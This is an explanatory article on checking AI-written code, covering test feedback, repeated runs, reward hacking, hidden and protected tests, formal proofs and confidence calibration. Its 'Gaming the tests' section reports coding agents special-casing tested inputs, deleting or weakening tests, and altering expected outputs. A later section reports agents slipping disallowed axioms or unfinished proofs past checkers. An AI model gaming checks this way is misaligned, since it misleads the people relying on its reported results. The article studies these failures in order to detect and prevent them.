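More specific feedback worked better. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired the code in about 30% of cases after the bare message, and in about 46% when told which tests had failed. Repeating the bare message took around three rounds to reach 46%.

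Occasional false alarms did little harm. When the researchers told agents that correct work had failed, the code still worked after about 98% of the needless repairs. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, though rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of checking. An imperfect outside check can therefore be useful if it catches enough real faults. As a reviewer, Opus 5.5 would raise few enough false alarms to be useful, but it would miss most of the faults.

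The messages in these experiments came from hidden tests that covered every request, and few teams have such tests. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each feature before asking for the next one, and to tell the agent what went wrong.

### When repeated attempts agree

Running an agent several times and looking for agreement can miss wrong fixes, because the agent may fail every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its fixes failed. Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a run that ends normally with a plausible change that does the wrong thing. These failures accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs, 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

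Mehta attributes the pattern to a misreading that the model repeats on every run, because the failed fixes for one task resembled each other far more than fixes for different tasks did. That is weak evidence, since any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same code. Stronger evidence is that most tasks had either five successes or none. But faulty tests could also produce that result, and OpenAI's audit found serious problems in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, so some of the repeated failures may have been correct fixes.

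Mehta also told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before changing any code. Its success rate barely changed, from 44.4% to 44.0%, although the number of tasks on which all five fixes failed fell from 19 to 16. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests catch more faults when the model writes them without seeing the code. The two results are compatible because writing the test first stops faulty code from influencing it, but a model that has misread the request will repeat the mistake in the test.

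These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their failure rates are out of date. Agreement between runs still calls for caution, because five runs of one model can all make the same mistake.

### Gaming the tests

In the cases so far, the agents mostly seem to have been wrong about their work. An agent can also game the tests by making them pass without doing what they are meant to check. Researchers often call this reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training usually rewards coding models for passing tests, which can encourage gaming.

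An agent can game tests by writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem, or by deleting a test, skipping it or altering its expected result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also counts it as gaming when an agent changes the stored data or saved outputs that tests use for comparison. Finding special-cased answers requires examining the submitted code, and finding weakened tests requires comparing the test files from before and after the agent's work. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) therefore uses a separate check for each. It doesn't count merely reading the tests as gaming.

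Researchers can measure gaming with tasks that agents can't pass honestly. ImpossibleBench puts a wrong expected value in a visible test, so a correct program fails, and an agent whose code passes has gamed the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses these tasks and tells agents not to change or bypass the tests. An honest agent can submit a correct program that fails, or stop and report the problem.

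*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems. When it was instructed not to, the rate fell to 20.0%. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%. Such an instruction therefore helps, but it can't be the only safeguard.

These rates don't show how often agents game tests in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. *Coding or Cheating?* found in November 2026 that nearly every frontier model it tested attempted gaming repeatedly, despite precautions, but its tasks were chosen for their difficulty. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which covers machine-learning research, the rate ranged from 0.1 instances per run for one GPT model to 1.6 for GLM-5.2. No agent gamed the task based on a mathematics contest, but auditors found gaming in most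 runs of another task. The rate depends on both the model and its opportunities to game the task, so a team can lower the risk by removing those opportunities.

### Taking control of the tests away from the author

The simplest precaution is to stop the agent from changing the tests its code must pass. CI can replace the test files in a submitted change with protected copies before running them. This prevents an agent from weakening a test, but not from writing code that special-cases the expected answers. Protection also gets in the way when a test needs to change. At 65% of the requests in BOBA-Bench, later development had superseded at least one test from earlier in the chain.

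A person therefore has to approve legitimate edits to the tests. A team can require this approval and show changes to tests, expected outputs and test settings separately from the rest of the change. The reviewer should look first for deleted tests, new skips and altered expected values. This takes some time on every such change, but much less than reading all the code. New tests are less urgent to review because they leave the existing checks in place. In one case in *The Verification Horizon*, an agent that had been told not to modify the tests added a test file for its own use, which broke the rule but didn't weaken any test.

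Hidden tests make special-casing much harder, since the agent doesn't know which inputs to recognise. On SpecBench, a benchmark that Sion and April describe, agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still failed hidden ones that combined several features. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running hidden tests costs about a tenth of a cent in computing per check, and the median check took 16 to 17 seconds. The main expense is writing and maintaining the tests.

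Agents make fewer errors when they can run the tests for earlier work, so it makes more sense to keep the regression tests visible and hide only a smaller set for acceptance. When a hidden test fails, Sion and April recommend giving the agent an example of the failure, with the input, what happened and the requirement it violates. The agent learns more than it would from a bare rejection, but doesn't see the test itself or the other hidden tests.

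These measures do little to catch a misreading of the specification that the code and tests share if the code's author also wrote the protected or hidden tests. To catch it, someone else has to write tests from the specification. Standards for critical software have long required independent verification, and Sion and April adapt the idea to agents. A separate agent, the verifier, writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface without seeing the code. It may read the code only after those tests are frozen, and can then add tests aimed at weak points. It reports faults but doesn't repair them, because a repair would make it a second author of the code.

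In a trial on three small services with 46 planted faults, a verifier working in a new conversation detected more faults than the original agent's tests did. A verifier from another company detected no more than the first verifier. The trial shows that a second agent can fill gaps in a test suite. But because the original programs were correct, it didn't measure how well a second agent catches a misreading of the task, where a different model might help most.

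Independent tests can also be wrong. Sion and April found that their verifier's tests rarely had incorrect expected results, but the BOBA-Bench results are much worse. When four models wrote tests from the specification alone, only 30% to 56% of their test suites accepted the developers' correct code. One bad test is enough to make a suite reject correct code, and BOBA-Bench's projects were more varied than Sion and April's three small services. Sion and April's verifier also had access to the program's public interface, so it had to guess less about names and formats. A team that uses such tests should expect to examine some of the failures before treating them as faults in the code.

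If a separate verifier reads "exceeds" correctly, its test will fail on the digit-shifting function. The failure doesn't show whether the test or the code is wrong, but it prompts someone to reread the request, which passing tests written by the original author would not have done.

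## Machine-checked proofs and the specification people must still read

Even independent tests cover only the inputs that a person or tool tries. A formal proof covers every input and can also reduce how much people have to read. A person approves a precise specification, and an AI model writes the code along with a proof that the code meets it. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks whether every step of the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. If the checker accepts it, nobody has to read the code to find out whether it meets the specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

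### The digit-shifting rule as a specification

The formal specification of a function usually has two parts. Preconditions describe the inputs that the function must handle, and postconditions describe what must be true of its result. If *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition, the proof has to establish that:

for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds

A property-based test checks the same kind of statement, but only on a sample of inputs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the digit-shifting request could look like this:

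```dafny
method CircularShift(x: int, shift: int) returns (result: string)
  requires x >= 0 && shift >= 0
  ensures shift > |Digits(x)| ==> result == Reverse(Digits(x))
  ensures shift <= |Digits(x)| ==> result == Rotate(Digits(x), shift)
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` lines are postconditions. `|Digits(x)|` is the number of digits, and `==>` means "implies". `Rotate` moves the last `shift` digits to the front. A reviewer would also have to read the short definitions of `Digits`, `Reverse` and `Rotate`.

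Suppose an agent submits the faulty function, which reverses the digits whenever the shift is greater than or equal to the number of digits. When the shift is greater, the code satisfies the first postcondition, which requires reversed digits. When the two are equal, the second postcondition applies, and it requires the digits in their original order, because rotating them by their full number changes nothing. Dafny would then have to prove that reversing a number's digits never changes them. That is false for 12, so no proof exists and Dafny rejects the function, even though nobody thought of testing a shift of 2.

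If the specification contains the same mistake as the code, with `>=` in the first postcondition and `<` in the second, Dafny will accept the faulty function. The mistake will at least be in a line that somebody is supposed to read. But for a function this small, the specification is about as long as the code, so the proof saves hardly any reading.

### What Dafny, Verus and Lean automate

Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus turn the code and its specification into logical formulas. They pass these to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that violate the specification and tries to show that none exist. Programmers help by adding hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. The solver may run out of time, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is wrong.

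Lean works differently, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains in its comparison of the three systems. A person or an AI writes commands, called tactics, that build a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof.

| System | Language of the code | What finds the proof | Main software to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Dafny, then translated into Python, Rust or another language | A solver, with hints | Verifier, solver and translator |
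| Verus | Rust | A solver, with hints | Verifier, solver and Rust compiler |
| Lean | Lean | A person or agent, using tactics | Kernel for the proof; compiler and runtime for the program |

Verus proofs tend to be harder than Dafny proofs, partly because a Verus proof must also show that no calculation exceeds the fixed limits on Rust's whole numbers. Dafny's whole numbers can be any size, so its proofs don't need this step.

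### What a proof takes on trust

A proof is only as reliable as its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the conclusion to hold. It includes the checker, the compiler, the hardware and any assumptions about code outside the proof.

Lean's kernel is small, and Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of it, so a team can check an important proof with more than one. But Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1 that made Lean display a bogus proof as correct. Some proof methods also require trusting more than the kernel. Lean's `native_decide` proves a statement by compiling and running code, so the result depends on the whole compiler. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), compiler bugs have made it possible to "prove" a contradiction this way, and any statement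 can be proved from a contradiction.

A sound proof about a program doesn't rule out bugs in the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with many malformed inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on.

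Proofs about large projects also rely on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications and verified solutions for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Proving every existing function that a fix calls would have been impractical, so they wrote axioms for those functions and tested the axioms by running the real code. In most cases they also verified a model of the fix in another language. AI auditors compared this model with the Python that runs, which provides evidence that the two match but does not prove it.

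Agents can add their own axioms or use commands such as Lean's `sorry`, which leaves a step unproved. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 once proofs with disallowed axioms were excluded. CI should therefore reject unfinished proofs and any axiom that isn't on an approved list.

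### How often AI models can prove their code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. It tested nine models on thousands of small tasks. The models had five attempts on most tasks and were shown the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model, 2025 | Solved by at least one of nine models |
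|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The Lean tasks included Verina, a collection of 189 short programming exercises, of which the best model solved 15.3%. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each solved all 189 as ordinary coding agents. The agents could use tools and keep revising their work, so the improvement isn't due only to better models.

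Progress on harder algorithms has also been fast. Early in 2026, *AlgoVeri* reported a 40.3% success rate for Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny on its benchmark of 77 classical algorithms. In Li and colleagues' tests, ordinary agents solved 69 to 71 of the 77 in Lean, where the solver automates less of the proof. Maestro, which coordinates several agents working on one proof, solved 76 with Opus 5.

Whole projects are harder because one function's proof can depend on facts about many others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for each of 43 Lean projects adapted from real software. GPT-5.5 completed 27 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but its code could still violate any of the rest. Newer models would probably do better, and some agents were still writing proofs when time ran out.

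Proofs about the designs of real systems, such as the rules by which several computers coordinate, also remain difficult. Each task in *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) is to prove a statement about a design or find a counterexample. In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest success rate, at 44.3%.

### A valid proof of a weak specification

The main objection to relying on proofs is that the specification may be wrong, incomplete or so weak that almost any code meets it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only a non-negative result. In Dafny, it could look like this:

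```dafny
method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the function, which returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. A stronger specification would require the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it.

A program can pass verification with no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that these programs would finish and avoid certain errors, but not that their answers were right. The example in the system's prompt also had no postcondition, so the result reflects the system's design more than the model's ability.

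Every verified component in the researchers' own system had a postcondition tied to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 14.8% failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could also contribute.

Proofs can also leave out speed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that verified 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. After translation into Python, only 6 of the 52 programs passed the contest's tests, while 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. Translation may have slowed the programs down, but slow algorithms are also often easier to prove correct, and Ye and colleagues found several cases in which an agent had chosen one.

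### Whether a specification is easier to check than code

One reply to the objection is that specifications are often much shorter than the code. Lean's presentation describes an AI conversion of zlib with a theorem only a few lines long, which is far easier to read than a compression library. The theorem establishes that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. This alone doesn't rule out a "compressor" that copies its input unchanged, but the converted library also had to pass zlib's test suite, which makes such a shortcut much less likely.

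The savings are less certain for projects with many detailed rules. The 43 projects in Vero have 2,705 specifications, or about 63 each, while GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of code per project. Reading the specifications could easily take longer than reading that code. People don't need to read the proofs, which had a median length of 1,077 lines.

Another reply is that people can test a specification without writing the function, by checking that it accepts known correct answers and rejects wrong ones. For the digit-shifting function, the specification should accept 12 as the result of shifting 12 by 2, and reject 21. People can also check that a version of the function with a known bug fails verification, or use mutation testing with the verifier in place of the tests.

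*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search function to show the different ways a specification can fail. The function takes a sorted list and a number, and returns the number's first position in the list, or −1 if it is absent.

| Fault in the specification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allows only lists in which every number is larger than the last | Code that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
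| Doesn't require the list to be sorted | Correct code can fail, because it must also handle unsorted lists |
| Doesn't allow the answer −1 | Correct code fails when the number is absent |
| Accepts any position that holds the number | Code that returns a later position can pass |

Testing has found many faults in published specifications. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found faults in 16 of Verina's 189 specifications and 18 of the 161 in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. Automated tests found 13 of the Verina faults in nine minutes. A later audit, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), lists 80 CLEVER entries with specification problems, so the earlier tests probably missed many, though the audit may also have counted more kinds of problem. Several of the problems came from missing parentheses, and in one entry a function that always returned −1 would have passed.

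### How often AI-written specifications match the request

Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They tested the specifications with the site's official tests and with inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. To pass, a specification had to classify every case correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%.

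Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification, it had solved 153 in Python. The model also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

Ma and colleagues studied specifications for real bug reports. Judged by the hidden tests, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without help and about 95% when it received a correct formal specification. Roughly a third of the gain came from learning which parts of the project to change. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one.

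In a separate experiment, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit in which AI reviewers looked for counterexamples. The most common problem was that a specification covered only some of the required behaviour. A proof can therefore be valid for every function the specification mentions and still miss a bug in a function it leaves out.

Newer models than these may write better specifications, but they still won't be able to settle every ambiguity from the request alone. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately determine whether a specification is correct, and suggests asking targeted questions. For example, an agent could ask whether 12 shifted by 2 should give 12 or 21. Most people could answer that more reliably than they could review the Dafny version.

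### Where proofs are worth the effort

Proofs are most useful where the correct behaviour is already settled and a rare mistake could do serious harm. In cryptography, for example, published standards define the correct output. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a routine that sometimes overwrote bytes it had just produced. The proof failed for exactly those cases, and the agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. The library's developers had independently found the same bug by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

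Parsers also have precise rules and often receive hostile input. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports three bugs that model checking found in production libraries, including code for reading web requests and JSON data. Earlier testing with random inputs and memory-error detectors had missed them. Model checking systematically explores a program's possible states, usually up to some limit.

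Proofs don't always uncover new bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, probably because the library had already undergone extensive testing. The verification did guarantee that certain memory errors can't occur in the verified functions, and it led to corrections to misleading documentation.

A failed proof can also reveal a disagreement about what the code should do. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the specification for a network-flow algorithm treated duplicate connections differently from the textbook definition. Opus 5 and Fable 5 both wrote the textbook algorithm, which passed every test, and the mismatch appeared only during the proof. Maestro couldn't change the specification, so it changed the code. In a real project, someone should first ask which definition the users need.

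User interfaces and product decisions rarely have a settled specification. People may need to try a new checkout page before they know what it should do, and they can't prove with a formula that it is easy to use. A team can still prove that the parts with exact rules are correct. For example, it could prove that an invoice's total equals the sum of its items plus tax, while people decide which customers should get a discount and how the page should explain it.

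## Computing and calibrating a confidence score for generated code

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a line, a function or a whole change is to be correct. It is weaker evidence than a proof or a test result, but most code has no formal specification, and its tests leave many inputs untried. If the scores are reliable, a team could read changes scored 0.6 closely and spend much less time on those scored 0.98.

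GPT-4o actually made the mistake in the digit-shifting function, and Gros and Devanbu (2025) use it in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* to show what such a score could do. Ideally, the line containing `>=` would get a low score and the other lines high ones. A reviewer would then know where to look even if nobody had thought to test the boundary.

### Token probabilities

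A system that records the probability of each token a model writes can combine these probabilities into a score in several ways:

average = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

product = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

minimum = the smallest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ

Suppose a model wrote the digit-shifting function in 50 tokens. It gave 49 of them a probability of 0.99, but gave `>=` only 0.4 because `>` was almost as likely. The average probability is 0.978, so the one doubtful token barely lowers the score. The product is much lower, at 0.24, but products also shrink as code gets longer. A function of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a product of 0.13 even though no token is doubtful. Taking the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens, corrects for length, but the result here is 0.972, which is again barely affected by the doubtful token.

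The minimum is 0.4, and it occurs at the fault, but the minimum can also occur at something harmless. For example, the function stores a position in a variable called `cut`, and a model might give that name a probability of only 0.2 because `split` or `index` would be equally good names.

All three scores measure how likely the text is, but likely code can be wrong. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completed a function for removing jobs from a list. The line it wrote had a bug, even though its average token probability was 91%. When the researchers tested thousands of line completions, only 52% of those with an average probability above 90% passed.

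### A stated probability

Asking a model for a number is simpler. Gros and Devanbu's prompt gives the model the lines of a finished function and asks for the probability that each line is correct and will not need editing. The model may reason in writing before it answers. GPT-4o returned a usable list of probabilities about 96% of the time.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with any model that accepts text. A variant asks whether the code is correct, true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score, which requires access to token probabilities. Both answers are generated text, and neither method ensures that code scored 0.9 is correct 90% of the time. Estimating the success of a whole agent run, with many files and commands, is even harder.

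### Agreement among repeated samples

A third method is to have the model solve the same problem several times and measure how much the solutions agree. Gros and Devanbu generate one main solution with the randomness turned off and five variants with it turned up. Each token in the main solution is scored by the fraction of variants that keep it, so if three of the five also have `>=`, that token scores 0.6. A line's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

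Comparing text counts harmless rewording as disagreement, so other researchers compare what the programs do. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes the usual procedure and applies it to programs sampled from several models, running them on the same inputs and grouping two together only if all their outputs match. The grouping is approximate because Rice's theorem rules out an exact general method.

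The spread across groups then gives a measure called semantic entropy. If *p*ⱼ is the share of samples in group *j*,

entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Lower entropy means higher confidence. Ten samples that all behave alike have an entropy of 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and a split of five and five gives 0.69.

The grouping depends on the inputs. The correct and faulty versions of the digit-shifting function land in the same group unless at least one input shifts a number by exactly as many places as it has digits. Samples can also share a mistake, as they did in Mehta's repeated runs. *Functional Entropy* (2026) points out that when all samples fall into one group, confidence is at its maximum whether or not the code is correct.

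*Functional Entropy* reports that code samples need to be grouped by behaviour for the method to work. The usual technique for prose, which has a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, put nearly all the code in one group and performed close to guessing. Even with good groups, entropy doesn't capture how much their behaviour differs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares two tasks on which ten samples split eight to two. The entropy is the same for both, but the model did better on one. The paper also measures the distance between the groups' behaviour, because a minority that differs on one rare input is less worrying than one that computes something else entirely.

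### A probe on internal activations

Repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed to generate code. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tries to avoid this by using a probe to predict whether entropy will be high. The probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Its input is the activations at a single token, either just before the model starts writing or just before it finishes.

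Gros and Devanbu train probes to predict faults directly. Their system feeds the finished code to a model, takes each token's activations from a middle layer, and compresses them to 32 numbers per token. For each line, it keeps the largest value at each of the 32 positions across the line's tokens. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning numbers into a probability, converts these 32 values into a score. The system learns both the compression and the regression from code in which the faulty tokens are marked.

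The activations can come from a different model than the one that wrote the code. GPT-4o's activations aren't public, so Gros and Devanbu fed its code to two much smaller open models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. A team could therefore run a probe on its own computers to score code from a closed commercial model.

| Source of the score | Access to a model's internals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
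| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model that wrote the code | Almost none |
| Stated probability | None | One more request |
| Agreement among samples | None | Several more solutions, and often running them |
| Probe | Activations from the author or from another model that reads the code | About a thousand labelled examples |

### Measuring how good a score is

Suppose a team has scored 100 changes and later learned which were correct. Sixty scored 0.9, and 45 of those were correct. The other 40 scored 0.5, and 20 of those were correct.

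Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes. To measure it, the team puts items with similar scores in the same bin and compares each bin's average score with the share that proved correct:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin × |share correct − average score|)

The first bin has an average score of 0.9, but only 75% of its changes were correct. In the second bin, the average score equals the fraction of changes that were correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

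The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a correct change as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, and averages the squared distance between score and outcome:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

In the example this is (45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.5²) ÷ 100 = 0.226. Lower is better, but the number means little alone, because a low Brier score is easy to get when almost all changes are correct. The Brier skill score therefore compares it with a forecaster who gives every change the overall success rate, *r*:

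Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score ÷ (*r* × (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is 0.65, so the forecaster's Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and the skill score is about 0.007. The team's scores are barely better than assigning 0.65 to every change.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct change scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The 65 correct and 35 incorrect changes form 2,275 pairs. The correct change scores higher in 900 pairs and ties in 1,075, so AUROC is 0.63.

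### Rescaling, and scores that are calibrated but useless

If a score is consistently too high, past results can correct it. The most common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

rescaled score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* × score + *b*))

With *a* at about 2.75 and *b* at about −1.37, the curve turns 0.9 into 0.75 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Both bins then match their outcomes:

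| Scores given to the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.226 | 0.007 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.066 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 for every change | 0 | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.5 |

Rescaling removes all the calibration error but raises the skill only to about 0.066, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. The last row is perfectly calibrated but gives a reviewer no reason to open one change before another. Platt scaling produces something like the last row whenever the original score carries no information, because the best-fitting curve is a flat line at the average. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse and warn that a low calibration error can hide it.

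The paper also mentions that Germany's weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. By that standard 0.066 is respectable, but a quarter of the changes in the better group are still wrong, which is too many to merge them unread. To skip review, a team needs a group of changes that are nearly all correct, and a modest skill score doesn't show that one exists.

Spiess and colleagues, whose results are the baseline for later work, tested GPT-3.5, Codex and the smaller CodeGen2 on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. For scores based on the average or product of token probabilities, calibration error before rescaling ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Rescaling cut the average error across all the scores they tried from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of that drop came from bucket collapse. The best skill score was 0.15 for writing functions and 0.05 for repairing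 bugs.

In one experiment, adding examples to the prompt helped more than rescaling. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a completed line was correct, its skill was 0 after rescaling. They then added five earlier completions to the prompt, each marked right or wrong. Randomly chosen completions made no difference, but ones chosen for their similarity to the new case raised the skill to 0.15. A team that records past changes and their outcomes already has examples to use.

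### Finding the faulty lines

Scoring individual lines requires knowing which lines are wrong, and a failed test doesn't show that. To find them, Gros and Devanbu repaired each faulty program with as few edits as possible and labeled whatever the repair changed as wrong.

They gave GPT-4o 1,775 programming problems, and it solved 46%. For each failure, they gave two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the details of the failing tests and a reference solution if one existed, and had them try to repair the code. They kept the smallest repair that passed every test. A token counts as faulty if the repair changes it or inserts something just before it, and a line counts as correct only if none of its tokens is faulty. By this rule, the digit-shifting function has one faulty line.

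The table gives their results for lines of GPT-4o's code. The last column covers only problems from RepoCod, a collection of functions from popular GitHub projects. The other columns combine RepoCod with three collections of self-contained exercises.

| Source of the score | Skill before rescaling | Skill after rescaling | Calibration error after rescaling | AUROC | Rescaled skill, GitHub code only |
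|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (minimum) | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Stated probability | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Probe, 0.5-billion model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Probe, 7-billion model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

After rescaling, token probability had the lowest calibration error but also the least skill, an example of bucket collapse in real data. Before rescaling, only the probes did better than giving every line the average success rate as its score.

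The probes score highest on the combined data, but on GitHub code they fall to 0.08 or less, and agreement among samples does best. For the GitHub column, Gros and Devanbu trained the probes only on the exercises, so the training data contained no similar code. Some of the probes' success on the combined data may also come from telling the collections apart. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one collection of exercises and 24% of those from GitHub, so a probe that only recognised the style of a problem would show some skill without detecting faults in the code.

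Stated probabilities did well on the short exercises, where the whole task fits in the prompt, but their skill score fell even further, from 0.17 to 0.03. The skill score for agreement among samples rose to 0.19, perhaps because models have learned from so much GitHub code that their samples vary where the right choice is unclear. That method still needed rescaling with labelled examples from the same collection, and its score before rescaling was −0.02.

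The labels for GitHub code are less precise than those in the digit-shifting example. For 84 of the 149 repaired GitHub functions, neither model found a working repair, so the researchers compared GPT-4o's code with the original developers' version. This marked an average of 64% of the tokens as faulty. A score can do well on such labels by predicting that the whole function is wrong, which is useful but doesn't tell a reviewer where to look. The researchers also discarded 401 failed solutions to contest problems for which they had no repair, so the hardest failures are missing from the data.

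### Scores for edits to existing code

Agents spend much of their time editing existing code, but Spiess and colleagues had little success with confidence scores for repairs. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, argue that the problem was averaging the token probabilities. When a model revises code, most tokens are copied or routine and have probabilities near 1. Only a few tokens determine whether the edit works, so their probabilities have little effect on the average.

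The researchers tested 14 open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on three tasks: fixing 777 bugs, fixing 1,041 security weaknesses and carrying out 900 requests from code reviewers. On all three tasks, token probabilities clustered near the top with a few very low outliers, as expected. They compared the average and the length-corrected product with three scores that look only at doubtful tokens: the minimum, the average of a handful of the lowest probabilities, and a score that gives more weight to tokens that strongly influenced the rest of the output.

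The minimum was the simplest of the three and worked best overall. On bug fixes, the rescaled average had only a single value for 5 of the 14 models. Rescaled minimum scores were spread over five to nine of the ten bins, with calibration errors of 0.04 to 0.08.

The minimum was less good at ranking responses to reviewers' requests, where the average and the length-corrected product did better. A security warning may only require setting one option to true, but a reviewer's request for a more unified design can be met in many ways. A low token probability may then only mean that several good options were available, as with `cut` and `split`.

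Fitting one curve to all edits also had limits on this task. Lin and colleagues tried local rescaling, which groups past edits into clusters with similar code and requests and fits a separate Platt curve to each cluster. The system adjusts a new edit's score with the curve from the nearest cluster. If the edit resembles none of the clusters, the system uses the general curve or leaves the score unchanged.

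The next table shows the minimum score for the strongest model on each task. The skill figures are approximate and are calculated from the study's success rates and Brier scores.

| Task and measure of success | Success rate | Calibration error, one curve | Calibration error, local curves | Skill, one curve | Skill, local curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes identical to the developers' (CodeLlama 70B) | 40.5% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
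| Security fixes that clear the scanner's warning (Llama 3.1 70B) | 72.9% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reviewers' requests, identical to the developers' edit (CodeLlama 70B) | 51.8% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

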